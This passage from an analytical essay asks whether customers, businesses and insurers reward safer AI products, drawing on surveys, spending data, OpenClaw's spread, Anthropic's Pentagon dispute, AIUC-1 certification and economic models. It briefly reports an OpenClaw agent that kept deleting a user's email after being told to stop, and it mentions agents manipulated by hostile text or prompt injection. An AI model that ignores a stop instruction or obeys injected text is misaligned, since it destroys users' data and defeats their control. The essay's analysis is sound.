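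Both statements can be true because customers notice some kinds of safety work and not others. Kate Jensen, who runs Anthropic's business in the Americas, told Kahn that many customers prefer Claude because they trust it to do what they ask. A customer who pays more for a reliable model might not pay anything for a filter that stops someone else from making a weapon.

### What people say they would pay for

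*Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) reports a choice experiment run in June 2026 with 1,999 American users of AI assistants. Each user chose six times between two imaginary subscription plans, or took neither. The plans varied at random in price, whether people read users' conversations, whether the company trains its models on those conversations, and whether answers contain sponsored content. This allowed Zou, who works at a company called Profound, to estimate the effect of each feature separately, which is rarely possible with sales figures.

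The value of a feature is its effect on people's choices divided by the effect of one dollar. If β_review measures how strongly human review puts people off a plan, and β_price how strongly each extra dollar does, then

value of avoiding human review = β_review / β_price

Removing human review made people 11.6 percentage points more likely to choose a plan, and each extra dollar in the monthly price made them about one point less likely. Having no human review was therefore worth about $11 a month to them.

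| Feature | Value per month | Choices in which it was the main reason |
|---|---|---|
| No human review of conversations | $11.20 | 29% |
| No sponsored answers | $6.46 | 16% |
| No training on conversations | $2.97 | 16% |
| Price | – | 38% |

Users valued privacy more when their tasks were more sensitive. Avoiding human review was worth $15.24 to them for highly sensitive tasks and $9.45 for tasks that weren't sensitive. But Zou left out the choices in which respondents took neither plan, so these values describe people who would buy some plan. The respondents also weren't spending real money, so the values may well be higher than what they would actually pay.

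None of the three features makes an assistant less likely to help a criminal, and removing human review could make it more likely to. A company that reads suspicious conversations can catch an attacker who has got past its filters, but human review is what these users would pay most to avoid. Anthropic's 30-day data retention rule for Fable created a similar conflict between protecting outsiders and pleasing buyers.

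People also do less about privacy than their stated concern suggests. More than 80 per cent of Zou's respondents said they were concerned about how companies use their conversations, but only 18 per cent had paid for a plan with better privacy. About 60 per cent didn't know whether their assistant's maker trains on what they type. Those who knew used an average of 0.34 more protective tools, such as history deletion, than those who didn't. Each extra point of concern on a five-point scale was associated with only 0.17 more. Zou concludes that people do little mostly because they lack information rather than interest.

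People also don't necessarily use the assistant they trust most. Among respondents who ranked both, 59 per cent trusted Claude more than ChatGPT, and 66 per cent trusted it more than Google's Gemini. But Claude was the main assistant of only 7 per cent of all respondents, compared with 58 per cent for ChatGPT and 25 per cent for Gemini. A third of respondents had used Claude in the past month, but only about one in five of those made it their main assistant, compared with about two in three of those who had used ChatGPT.

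Many people who might value Claude's reputation don't know about it. In Zou's survey, 41 per cent of people who had heard of Claude but didn't use it put it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 76 per cent of its users. The survey can't show whether using Claude builds trust or whether people who already trust it are more likely to try it.

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) looks at how much people would pay for AI agents in everyday life and at work. People who trusted AI more were more likely to say they would pay a monthly fee (odds ratio 1.52). For example, if half of one group would pay, about 60 per cent of a group one unit higher on the trust measure would. But among people who would pay, those with more trust didn't offer significantly more.

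That survey measured trust in AI generally, not in a particular company. If greater trust brings in customers, some may go to a less careful rival. The median offer was also only $2 a month for help with mental health, compared with $8.99 for help at work, although bad advice about mental health can do serious harm.

### What businesses buy

Some business buyers seem to look for safety. Nick Johnston, who manages technology partnerships at the software company Salesforce, told Kahn that Salesforce's customers had pushed the company to work more closely with Anthropic because they felt Claude was more secure than its competitors. The pressure came especially from finance and health care companies, which hold confidential records and would themselves be harmed if an attacker tricked a model into revealing them. Johnston works with Anthropic, and he reported what customers said without giving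 figures on what they bought.

Anthropic has won business customers. Ramp, which provides corporate cards and bill payment to American companies, publishes the share of businesses that pay each AI supplier. Its economist, Ara Kharazian, writes a monthly letter about the results. In the table, January's figures come from Axios' *Anthropic subscription surge cuts into OpenAI's lead* (2026), April's from The Decoder, and the others from Kharazian's letters.

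| Month in 2026 | Pay Anthropic | Pay OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| January | 20% | 36% |
| February | 24.4% | about 35% |
| March | 30.6% | 35.2% |
| April | 34.4% | 32.3% |
| July | 43.5% | 39.7% |
| August | 43.8% | 39.8% |
| October | 44.8% | 40.6% |

The jump between April and July is probably misleading. *OpenAI випереджає Anthropic серед бізнес-користувачів* (Сизов, 2026) gives 41 and 39 per cent for May, so both companies would have gained about seven points in a month. Ramp may have changed how it calculates the shares.

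Ramp's customers also aren't typical. Ramp's *Business Spending Report Spring 2026* (2026) estimates that 50.4 per cent of American businesses paid for AI in March, alongside a government estimate of 18.9 per cent. The Decoder notes that the index shows whether a company pays a supplier, but not how much. A company with two suppliers counts for both. In February, Kharazian (2026) reported that 16 per cent of businesses paid both OpenAI and Anthropic, twice as many as a year earlier, and suggested that different teams may prefer different models.

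Kahn also cites a survey in which Anthropic had about a third of the business market in 2025, OpenAI 25 per cent and Google about 20 per cent. Menlo Ventures, which published the survey, invests in Anthropic, and OpenAI disputes the figures.

Anthropic says its run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) grew from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion in May 2026. It is hard to attribute a fivefold rise in five months to safety, especially since Anthropic arguably weakened its public commitment to safety in that period by dropping its pledge to pause in February.

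Claude's success in coding is a better explanation. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, reports that engineering teams accounted for 72 per cent of the October AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department. Kahn says Claude has won business customers largely because it does the tasks they care about better than its rivals. The design company Figma chose Claude for a new product because of the code it wrote, and Microsoft chose it because it handled spreadsheets and presentations better than OpenAI's models. Distribution also helped, since Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, offers Claude through the world's largest cloud service.

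Claude usually costs more than its competitors, so a low price doesn't explain Anthropic's lead. In Ramp's *How did Anthropic do it?*, Kharazian judged Claude Code roughly comparable to OpenAI's Codex, which was cheaper. Yet of the businesses buying AI for the first time and choosing between Anthropic and OpenAI, about 70 per cent chose Anthropic. He didn't think performance alone could explain this, and suggested that Claude had become fashionable.

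A reputation for safety may be part of that appeal, but recommendations from engineers who were already using Claude may be too. A survey could ask first-time buyers why they chose Claude. A stronger test would be to offer buyers two equally good coding agents at the same price, one with better safeguards, and see which they choose.

Comparing Anthropic's models with one another keeps the supplier the same. Claude Fable 5 was its most capable model on general sale in early July 2026 and had stricter filters than its older models. According to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*, Fable accounted for only 6 per cent of the tokens (the units of text customers pay for) that businesses bought from Anthropic, and 11.4 per cent of their spending on its models. OpenAI's top model, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for 25 per cent of OpenAI's tokens and 23 per cent of spending.

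Kharazian at first attributed Fable's weak sales to its price, which was twice Sol's. Сизов reports that Kharazian later also mentioned the requirement that customers let Anthropic keep their data. Neither explanation is evidence that Fable's extra safeguards attracted buyers, and the data requirement was itself a safeguard.

In late July, Anthropic began selling Claude Opus 5 at half Fable's price. According to WVU (2026), a newsletter from West Virginia University, Opus 5 beat Fable on two tests, set off the safety filters about 85 per cent less often and came without the data retention rule. Because these changes came together, sales of Opus 5 can't show whether buyers wanted lighter safeguards or just a cheaper model. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* describes businesses that steered their employees towards cheaper models, which suggests that cost mattered a great deal. Businesses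 buy AI mainly for coding. Their recorded reasons for choosing a coding agent are quality and cost, and there is little sign that they choose the safer one.

### OpenClaw and its isolated versions

In early 2026, individual developers could choose between a powerful agent, OpenClaw, and safer versions of it. OpenClaw is a free assistant that runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through chat apps. Peter Steinberger started it as a weekend project in November 2025. It could run programs and use the internet with few limits on what it could access. According to Storyboard18's *Clawdbot becomes OpenClaw after trademark checks as open-source AI project evolves* (2026), Steinberger and his colleagues repeatedly warned that it wasn't yet safe for mainstream use, partly because hostile text could manipulate it, and asked people without technical skills to stay away.

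These warnings didn't stop OpenClaw from spreading. Users of GitHub, a website for sharing code, can star a project, which works much like a public bookmark. OpenClaw had more than 100,000 stars after about two months, and Willison (2026) counted 196,000 in mid-February. By late August it had about 388,000, according to GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it*, which calls OpenClaw the fastest-growing project in the site's history.

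TechBullion's *OpenClaw Has 230,000 GitHub Stars and a Security Problem* reports that Summer Yue, a researcher at Meta, soon lost weeks of email when her agent kept deleting messages after she told it to stop. Within a week, Meta had banned OpenClaw from work devices. Researchers also found more than 30,000 copies that anyone on the internet could use without logging in, according to the article. The article promotes a company that runs OpenClaw for customers, so its author had reason to emphasise the dangers of running it at home.

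Developers released safer versions of OpenClaw almost immediately. VentureBeat reports that NanoClaw, a smaller and more secure version that runs the agent in a container, came out on 31 January. The chipmaker Nvidia then released NemoClaw, which places OpenClaw itself inside a sandbox. Companies evidently expected safety to attract customers. The founder of AI.com advertised a version of OpenClaw as both secure and easy to use, though Willison found that visitors could only reserve a name.

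The isolated versions attracted far fewer stars than the original. OSSInsight's *116,000 Stars in 8 Weeks* (2026) compared OpenClaw, which then had 336,000 stars, with four from-scratch rewrites. NanoClaw had the fewest, at 25,000. ZeroClaw, which its makers promoted for running on $10 hardware, had 29,000. Nanobot had 36,000, but some of its users may also have cared about safety, since its makers promised code short enough to check in an afternoon. OpenAlternative's *NemoClaw* puts Nvidia's version at 22,679 stars, about a seventeenth of OpenClaw's total.

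But stars don't show which version people kept using. Someone who tries a program and deletes it the next day has no reason to remove the star. A person who installs NemoClaw still uses OpenClaw, so NemoClaw's stars don't count people who left the original. None of these projects seems to have published how many people still run it.

OpenClaw users may have been able to get isolation without switching products. ClawBeat's *Why Everyone Stopped Talking About OpenClaw?* (2026) reports that newer versions run the agent in containers, after security problems led companies to ban the original design. ClawBeat is summarising a blog post, so this is weak evidence. If it is right, OpenClaw, like MongoDB, became popular first and added the missing protection later.

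Developers experimenting on their own computers showed little preference for isolation when they chose OpenClaw. Employers were more cautious, and sellers of safer versions mostly targeted them. But even for companies, safety may not decide which isolated version succeeds. Torsten Volk, an analyst at Omdia, said in TechTarget's *Nvidia NemoClaw, JFrog shore up OpenClaw security* that the concept wasn't unique and that success would depend on making it easy for developers to use.

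### Demand for fewer restrictions

Some customers may prefer a model with fewer safeguards even if the safer one is just as easy to use. Amodei told Kahn that companies that depend on advertising have an incentive to make their products addictive, and that this leads to products such as "AI girlfriends". Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, so he was also describing his competitors' market.

In Zou's survey, 28 to 38 per cent of people used AI for company, depending on age group. That doesn't mean they wanted the assistant to drop its limits, and the survey didn't ask about this. Distrust was the main reason people gave for not using AI for companionship, while cost was the main reason for not using it for coding or work. A company that seems trustworthy may therefore have more to gain in personal conversation than at work.

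In the *RefusalBench* results for protein design, Grok refused far fewer harmless requests than Claude did. About 20 per cent of Zou's respondents had used Grok in the past month, but fewer than 2 per cent made it their main assistant. The share of businesses paying Grok's maker, SpaceXAI, rose from 4 per cent in July to 6.3 per cent in October, which Kharazian attributes to its coding products and a popular agent. Neither the survey nor the business figures show that customers chose Grok because it had fewer restrictions.

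These figures would miss much of the demand for role-play that the main assistants refuse. Someone who uses a specialised app or runs a model at home wouldn't appear in Zou's market shares, and an employer is unlikely to pay for such role-play with a company card.

### When Anthropic refused the Pentagon

The American military openly demanded fewer restrictions on Claude, the first AI system on its classified network. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) bases its timeline of the dispute over Anthropic's limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance on a later court opinion. In January 2026, Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, ordered that its AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On 24 February he gave Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, three days to agree, and Anthropic refused on the 26th.

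Anthropic's refusal to drop its limits on Claude's use cost it a contract worth up to $200 million, according to AP's *What to know about the clash between the Pentagon and Anthropic* (2026), and OpenAI stepped in to supply the Pentagon instead. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's AI safeguards row* reports that officials expected Claude to be hard to replace, and that rivals that had agreed to drop their limits were not yet in the classified system. The Pentagon gave up a product it valued because of the seller's restrictions, not because it had found a better model.

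The lost contract was small for Anthropic, which had about $14 billion in annual revenue, but the company also risked losing other customers. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. Gold (2026) reports in *Anthropic says the Pentagon’s supply chain risk label will have less business* that the formal letter was much narrower. Amodei read it as only stopping contractors from using Claude directly in their work for the Pentagon. Microsoft's lawyers agreed, and Microsoft continued to offer Claude to its other customers.

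Meanwhile, some consumers turned against OpenAI. According to *Anthropic's Rise* (2026), a blog post, uninstalls of ChatGPT rose by 295 per cent in one day, and Claude reached first place in Apple's App Store. It is hard to judge how large that rise was without knowing the usual number of uninstalls. If one user in 5,000 deletes an app on a normal day, a 295 per cent increase would bring that to about four in 5,000.

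About four months after the refusal, only 7 per cent of users in Zou's survey relied mainly on Claude. That share may have been even lower in January, but Zou has no earlier figure to compare it with.

The effect on businesses is also hard to see. Anthropic's share in Ramp's index rose by about 3 points in January, 4.9 in February and 6.3 in March. The break with the Pentagon came on 27 February, so almost all of the first two months' growth happened before it. The monthly gain had already increased by nearly two points between January and February. Another increase of that size would have made March's gain about 6.8 points, slightly more than the actual figure.

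Anthropic's gain was smaller in April, at 3.8 points, and only a third of a point in August. OpenAI's share hardly changed in March but fell by almost three points in April. Some of that fall could be a delayed reaction to the dispute, since companies may wait for a subscription to expire before they change supplier. The March figures come from Ramp's *What drives AI adoption?* (2026), which Kharazian wrote with the investment firm Coatue. The dispute may have won Anthropic some business customers for a few months, but these figures would be much the same if it had won none.

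People who switched in those weeks were responding to how two companies had behaved, not to a safer product, since the dispute didn't change Claude. Most of the people Anthropic's limits protect will never buy Claude, so this episode is unusual evidence that some consumers will reward a company for protecting others, at least when the issue is in the news and switching takes almost no money or effort.

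Anthropic's loss of military business lasted longer. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that on 27 August a federal judge ruled that the Pentagon may choose another supplier but may not punish Anthropic by telling contractors to end unrelated business with it. A month later, in a separate case, an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's decision to exclude Claude, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Seven months after Anthropic's refusal, the Pentagon could still keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it.

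## Under what conditions does the safer design win?

Anthropic's limits on Claude cost it the Pentagon's business and may have won it some consumers, so the same restriction can attract one buyer and repel another. The evidence so far suggests that a safer design has the best chance of winning customers under five conditions:

1. The safeguard saves the user more than it costs, compared with the product the user would otherwise choose.
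2. The buyer bears the losses that the safeguard prevents.
3. The buyer can see the difference before paying.
4. The safeguard is on by default and easy to install.
5. Law, insurance or purchasing rules make the seller of an unsafe product pay for it.

A product doesn't need to meet all five conditions. A safeguard can sell without saving its users anything if a strict law requires it, or without a legal requirement if it saves them enough.

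### The saving has to beat the real rival

Customers have little reason to keep a safeguard that takes more of their time than it saves. In the earlier example, isolation and rollback saved almost 12 minutes per job compared with step-by-step approval. If they take two hours to set up, a developer who would otherwise approve each step recovers that time after about ten jobs, but one who would otherwise use the unguarded agent never does, because that agent was slightly faster.

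A safer design can also lose a selling point when the competing product changes. Now that auto mode is Claude Code's usual default, a company selling sandboxes can no longer promise to save most new users hours of approving actions. It has to persuade them that the reviewing model's mistakes do serious damage.

A safeguard can still spread without saving its users anything. Separating websites from one another made Chrome use more memory and didn't speed up anyone's work, but Google could turn it on for people who had chosen Chrome for other reasons.

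### The buyer has to bear the loss

Buyers have a financial reason to pay for a safeguard only if they would otherwise pay for the accident. American railways could put off buying safer brakes for freight trains partly because brakemen suffered most of the injuries. Similarly, an engineer who chooses a coding agent may benefit from its speed while the company's security department deals with a leaked password.

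A small firm may not bear the whole loss even if it is legally liable for all of it. Suppose a start-up has $1 million in assets and uses an agent that has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing $100 million of damage. The expected damage is $100,000, but the owners can lose only what the firm has, so their expected loss is $1,000. They would reject a $5,000 safeguard that removes the risk, even though it would prevent expected damage of 20 times its price.

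People who would bear the loss themselves don't always choose the safer design. OpenClaw spread quickly among people who stood to lose their own files and email. Some may have thought the agent was worth the risk, while others probably didn't expect an accident to happen to them.

### The buyer has to see the difference

A buyer can compare the price and speed of two agents in an afternoon, but not how often each will delete the wrong records. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) explains how this kind of ignorance can drive good products out of a market, using used cars as its main example. Owners know whether their car is bad (a "lemon"), but buyers don't, so good and bad cars sell at the same price. That price is too low for the owners of good cars, who withdraw them from sale. The average quality of the remaining cars falls, and buyers offer even less.

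In Akerlof's model, this can destroy the market. Car quality, x, is spread evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values a car at x and a buyer values it at 1.5x, so both would gain from every sale if they knew the quality. But at a price p, only owners who value their car at p or less will sell. The average quality on offer is then p/2, which is worth only 0.75p to a buyer, so no car is sold at any price.

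Sellers of AI agents can also exploit buyers' ignorance by making the agents less safe. Suppose a guarded agent costs $90 a month to supply and is worth $120 to a buyer, while an unguarded one costs $60 and is worth $70. If buyers can't tell them apart and half of the agents on sale are guarded, buyers will pay up to $95. At that price, a seller earns $5 on a guarded agent and $35 on an unguarded one, so some sellers drop the safeguard. Once fewer than 40 per cent of agents have it, the price no longer covers the cost of a guarded agent, and the remaining sellers of guarded agents stop offering them.

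Akerlof listed several institutions that counteract the problem, including guarantees, brand names and licences. A guarantee works because it costs a careful seller less. Suppose a seller promises $10,000 to any customer whose records its agent destroys. The promise costs $10 per customer each month if the agent destroys the records of one customer in 1,000 that month, and $100 if it destroys those of one in 100. A careless seller can't afford to match the promise, so buyers can infer which agent is safer.

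However, guarantees for AI agents would have gaps. The seller may argue that the customer gave a bad instruction, and a guarantee against deleting records doesn't show whether the agent will leak them. A brand name lets dissatisfied customers punish the seller by buying elsewhere next time, but this works best for failures that are frequent and public. A company with a good reputation can also save money by neglecting safety until its customers notice.

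### What a certificate can add

Buyers can also rely on somebody else's tests. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) is a start-up that sells insurance for AI agents and has written a standard for them called AIUC-1. According to Fortune (2025), AIUC co-founder Rune Kvist compares the standard with SOC 2, a security certificate that helped start-ups win the trust of business customers.

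According to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*, the standard requires a company to monitor its AI systems, flag high-risk outputs for a person to review, and give users a way to report problems as they happen. At least every three months, outside testers must check whether the agent produces harmful answers or strays beyond its intended use. Regular testing matters because a seller can change the model behind an agent at any time, which makes an old result less informative.

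Schellman, one of the firms that audit agents for the certificate, describes how a company gets it. AIUC first helps the company fix any gaps. AIUC then attacks the working agent, for example with prompt injections and attempts to make it leak data or misuse its tools. Finally, an independent auditor examines the evidence. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* describes BSI's part as an audit of the company's policies, processes and operational controls.

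A buyer can learn more from AIUC's certification than from a sales demonstration. But AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificate and sells the insurance. The company seeking the certificate chooses its auditor, so an auditor that wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. If AIUC must pay when a certified agent causes damage, it has a reason to test honestly, and that reason is stronger the more of each claim it pays itself. No published study seems to compare accidents at certified and uncertified companies.

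How inspectors are paid can matter as much as what they test. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a system in which governments require AI companies to hire private inspectors. Careful inspection costs the inspector one unit and detects an unsafe company 60 per cent of the time, while careless inspection costs nothing but never detects one.

Suppose the government pays inspectors 1.2 units for each unsafe company they catch. Companies can see which inspectors are careful and behave safely under them, so a careful inspector catches nobody and loses the one unit that careful inspection costs. Inspectors learn to stop looking, and the companies become unsafe again. Suppose instead that the government pays every inspector 1.2 units but takes the money back from any who missed an unsafe company. When companies adapt to their inspector, a careful inspector keeps 0.2 units and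 a careless one gets nothing. In the simulations, many inspectors, but not all, then chose to be careful. The scheme works only if the government can find out what the inspectors missed.

### Defaults decide for people who never choose

The small survey on sandboxes suggested that many users never consider whether they want a safeguard. If the seller turns isolation on by default, one engineering team does the work instead of thousands of customers. The safeguard also must not interfere with users' work, because a developer whose agent can't reach the websites it needs will soon look for the setting that turns the sandbox off.

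Rust is an exception, because programmers have to learn it and choose it for each new component. Google's developers still adopted it for much of Android's new code, where it was associated with fewer revisions and rollbacks. An inconvenient safeguard can succeed if its users benefit often enough to notice.

Making a safeguard the default gets more people to use it without necessarily winning any customers. Someone who chooses Codex because it writes good code also gets its sandbox, but OpenAI would have made the sale without the sandbox.

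### Making the unsafe seller pay

Buyers may not pay for a safeguard that protects only strangers, but liability can give the seller a reason to add it. If an agent without the safeguard does $50 of damage to strangers per customer each year, and a $20 safeguard would prevent it, a seller who must pay for the damage saves $30 by adding it. The saving disappears if victims can't prove which company was responsible.

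Insurance can have a similar effect if safer customers pay less. Fortune reports that Kvist sees it as a third way to encourage responsible development, alongside regulation, which is hard to get right, and voluntary commitments, which AI companies are already retreating from. According to Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*, ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, was the first company to get a policy backed by AIUC-1 certification. Certification includes more than 5,000 simulated attacks, and the policy covers what the agents do when customers use them.

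Smaller businesses will soon be able to buy cover as well. National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks* reports that from January 2027 the insurer Cowbell plans to cover American businesses whose agents exceed their authority, act without a required approval or expose data. The insurance helps victims get paid, but it rewards safety only if the insurer charges less for safer agents or requires safeguards. If every business pays the same premium, insurance can give them less reason to choose a safer agent, because the insurer pays for accidents.

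Other insurers are trying to avoid AI risks altogether. According to National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers*, an American organisation that writes standard insurance wording published exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The insurer Berkley has gone further, with an "absolute" exclusion for claims arising from anyone's use of AI. A business that loses its cover must bear its own losses, which gives it more reason to choose a safe agent. But an exclusion this broad applies however safe the agent is, so a careful seller can't offer its customers cheaper insurance.

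Insurance is still too small to influence the largest AI developers much. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a *Wall Street Journal* report, says the reinsurer Munich Re covers errors by AI models up to $50 million. Insurers who specialise in AI put the biggest companies' potential liabilities at tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars. These insurers have an interest in high estimates, but $50 million would cover only 0.5% of even a $10 billion claim. A small policy can still reassure investors and regulators, because insurers often simulate how an AI system fails before covering it.

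Insurance for agents is also hard to price. Li, writing as an actuary in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, points out that it was difficult to reconstruct why OpenClaw deleted Summer Yue's email, because agents keep few records and don't always behave the same way twice. A complete log of an agent's actions could therefore make the agent easier to insure, even if the log prevents no accidents.

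Penalties can also encourage secrecy. The venture capitalist David Sacks, who sits on a White House task force on AI, suggested that insurance could strengthen the voluntary agreement on internal controls that leading AI companies signed in September 2026. According to Hindustan Times, he thinks an insurer could sometimes refuse to cover executives' personal liability if employees had reported a safety problem internally. That would give executives a reason to fix safety problems, but also to discourage employees from reporting them.

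Large customers can set their own conditions, as Meta did when it banned OpenClaw from work devices. Their rules don't always favour the safer seller. The Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use" penalised Anthropic for having more restrictions than its rivals.

### A model in which competition rewards safety

In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) asks how much companies would spend on safety if they cared only about profit. In his model, one provider sells access to an AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency loses reputation or pays a penalty. The provider doesn't pay for such accidents directly. Both the provider and the firms can reduce accidents by paying for more safety training.

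A firm's cost for each unit it sells is

a + b/n^β

Here n is the effective amount of safety data behind the chatbot, including the provider's contribution. The cost a would remain even with perfect training, b measures the extra cost of having little safety data, and β measures how quickly more data reduces that extra cost. If a is $2, b is $10 and β is 0.5, a booking costs $3 with 100 units of data, $2.50 with 400 and $2.25 with 1,600.

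A firm with lower costs can sell more, partly by taking customers from its competitors. The firm counts those sales as a gain, but for the industry as a whole they cancel out. Each firm therefore aims for more safety data than would maximise the industry's total profit. Tsoy's formulas imply that it aims for

((2 + γ(m − 2)) / (2 − γ))^(1/(1+β))

times as much, where m is the number of firms and γ, between 0 and 1, measures how similar their products are. With β at 0.5, two firms that sell rather different products (γ = 0.2) aim for about 7 per cent more than the industry's ideal amount. Five firms with very similar products (γ = 0.8) aim for about 2.4 times as much. This doesn't mean that more competitors always make products safer. Each firm also sells less when there are more of them, so it has less to gain from reducing its cost per booking.

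The provider may spend less on safety than even the industry's own interests justify. Suppose safety training would cost it $1 million and save ten travel agencies $200,000 each. The industry would gain $1 million overall. But if the provider can capture only 40 per cent of those savings through higher fees, it receives $800,000 and loses $200,000. The agencies would be better off paying for the training together, but each negotiates its own fee, so the provider doesn't do the training.

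Making the provider liable doesn't necessarily increase investment in safety. If a regulator moves part of the agencies' existing liability to the provider, the provider raises its fees to match, and nobody invests more. Entirely new liability increases investment if safety data can prevent most of the accidents. Otherwise, it mainly makes the business less profitable and may reduce investment.

These results depend on strong assumptions. Tsoy considers smaller errors, such as toxic answers and bad advice, but not catastrophic risks. He also assumes that additional safety data never makes the model less useful, but some of the safety training described earlier made models refuse more harmless requests. And the firms in his model bear the cost of accidents, so the second condition is already met.

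### A model in which the unsafe firm is faster

Bova and colleagues assume nearly the opposite. In their model, AI companies race to bring a new capability to market, and a company that skips safety work moves faster. It wins the whole prize against a safe rival unless its system causes a disaster.

In one of their examples, skipping safety makes a company 1.5 times as fast but carries a 60 per cent risk of disaster. Suppose the prize is worth 100 units per period of development, and ignore the small direct cost of safety. If both companies are safe, each has an even chance of winning, so each can expect 50. If only one skips safety, it wins sooner, which raises the value of its prize to 150 per period. It has a 40 per cent chance of keeping that prize, so it can expect 60, while its safe rival gets nothing. If both skip safety, each can expect 30. Each company therefore gains by skipping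 safety whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did.

With the same speed advantage, the companies as a group do better by being safe once the risk of disaster exceeds about 33 per cent. But without inspectors, companies that copy their more successful rivals tend to remain unsafe until the risk exceeds about 78 per cent. Bova and colleagues call the range between these thresholds the "dilemma zone". The thresholds don't account for harm to anyone outside the industry, so the public would probably want caution at a lower risk.

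The two models reach opposite conclusions because safety lowers a firm's costs in one and slows it down in the other. If skipping safety made a company slower, perhaps because it had to keep repairing its system, the safe company would win and the dilemma would disappear. Competition would discourage the safety investment that Tsoy expects if each improvement delayed a travel agency's chatbot until rivals had taken its customers.

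Neither paper tests its assumption on real companies, and which model fits depends on the safeguard. Android's experience with Rust suggests that some safety work saves developers time. OpenAI's several-week delay to GPT-6 Astra shows that other safety work delays a company with strong competitors. The same developer can have good commercial reasons to prevent everyday errors and much weaker ones to test for a rare catastrophe.

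### Rivals can copy a safeguard

Even a safeguard that customers want may not give its inventor an advantage for long. Anthropic published the code for Claude Code's sandbox so that other developers could build the same protection into their agents. The sandbox relies on Mac and Linux features that competitors could already use. Anthropic therefore can't expect to keep many customers just because rival agents lack isolation.

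The value of being first with a safeguard depends on how long rivals take to catch up. If a safeguard costs $3 million to develop and brings in an extra $500,000 a month until others copy it, it pays for itself only if they take more than six months. A company that publishes its code gives up most of that lead, but outside programmers may find faults in the code, and customers may become less afraid of agents in general if other companies use the safeguard and have fewer accidents.

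Some advantages are harder to copy. A competitor can fit similar sensors to its cars, but it can't match Waymo's safety record without driving millions of miles. A long history of few insurance claims would also be hard to copy. Patents can protect an invention for a time, as they did for Westinghouse's brakes.

When copying is easy, the standard probably rises for everyone. Customers come to expect isolation, so companies must offer it to avoid losing sales but no longer gain any from it. The same happens in Tsoy's model, where the firms are alike, so they all invest the same amount in safety and none gains market share from it.

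A shared standard may be better for users than one company's lasting advantage, because it protects every company's customers. But it gives companies less reason to develop the next safeguard, since the inventor pays for the work and its rivals get the benefit. A company may still go first if the safeguard pays for itself quickly. Otherwise, companies may have to share the cost, or a government may have to fund or require the safeguard.

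### The conditions in five cases

The table applies the conditions to five cases. The judgements are rough, and five cases are too few to show which condition matters most. Rust and Waymo did well, and in both cases the company that chose the safer design would otherwise have paid for much of the damage.

| Case | Saves more than it costs? | Buyer bears the loss? | Visible before paying? | Default and easy? | Unsafe seller or user pays? | Result |
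|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air brakes on American freight trains | Doubtful at first; better after 1887 | Mostly no; brakemen did | Yes, in public trials | No; every car needed a pipe | Only after the 1893 Act | Slow adoption, then compulsory |
| Transactions across documents in MongoDB | Yes for linked records, less so for simple ones | Partly; an application's users could suffer too | Often not until the application grew | No; missing until 2018 | Little sign of it | Grew without them, added them later |
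| Rust in Android | Probably, through fewer rollbacks | Largely; Google repairs the faults | Yes, to Google's engineers | Partly; one component at a time | Little sign of it | More new Rust than C++ by 2025 |
| Isolated versions of OpenClaw | Nobody has measured it | Yes, for people using it at home | Partly | No; users had to seek them out | Only through some employers' bans | Far fewer stars than the original |
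| Waymo's robotaxis | Unclear; fares were higher than Uber's | Partly; other road users share the danger | To regulators and insurers more than to riders | Yes; built into the service | Yes in California, less so in Texas | Kept its permits and grew |

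## Is anyone safer if a safeguard is used to go faster?

A safeguard can win customers without making anyone safer. With brakes twice as strong, the driver in the earlier example could do 118 km/h instead of 88 and still stop within 100 metres. A driver who uses the whole improvement for speed arrives sooner but needs the same distance to stop. A crash at full speed is also worse, because a car's kinetic energy grows with the square of its speed and is about 1.8 times as high at 118 km/h as at 88.

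The faster driver is also worse off when an obstacle appears closer than expected. If a lorry blocks the road 70 metres ahead, the slower car with weak brakes hits it at about 56 km/h. The faster car with strong brakes hits it at about 79 km/h, with twice the energy. A driver who kept to 88 km/h with the strong brakes would stop after 62 metres, and could drive at 94 km/h without hitting the lorry. Stronger brakes can therefore make a driver both faster and safer, but only if the driver uses some of the extra braking power to stop in a shorter distance.

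Gibson and Crooks argued in 1938 that better brakes "will not in themselves make driving the automobile any safer", because drivers soon learn the new stopping distance and keep the same relative safety margin as before. This response is usually called risk compensation, which means taking more risk because a safeguard makes each act safer. Vrolix (2006) quotes them at the start of *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety*, a review of later research.

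### More runs and larger failures

For an AI agent, the total depends on three things:

total harm = number of runs × chance of failure × average damage per failure

Extra use can outweigh a lower failure rate, as in the earlier example of the agents that pay invoices. Suppose a safeguard cuts an agent's failures from 4 per cent of runs to 1 per cent, and the customer then runs it ten times as often. A customer who used to have four failures in 100 runs would now have ten in 1,000. Failures would have fallen only if the customer had run the agent less than four times as often as before.

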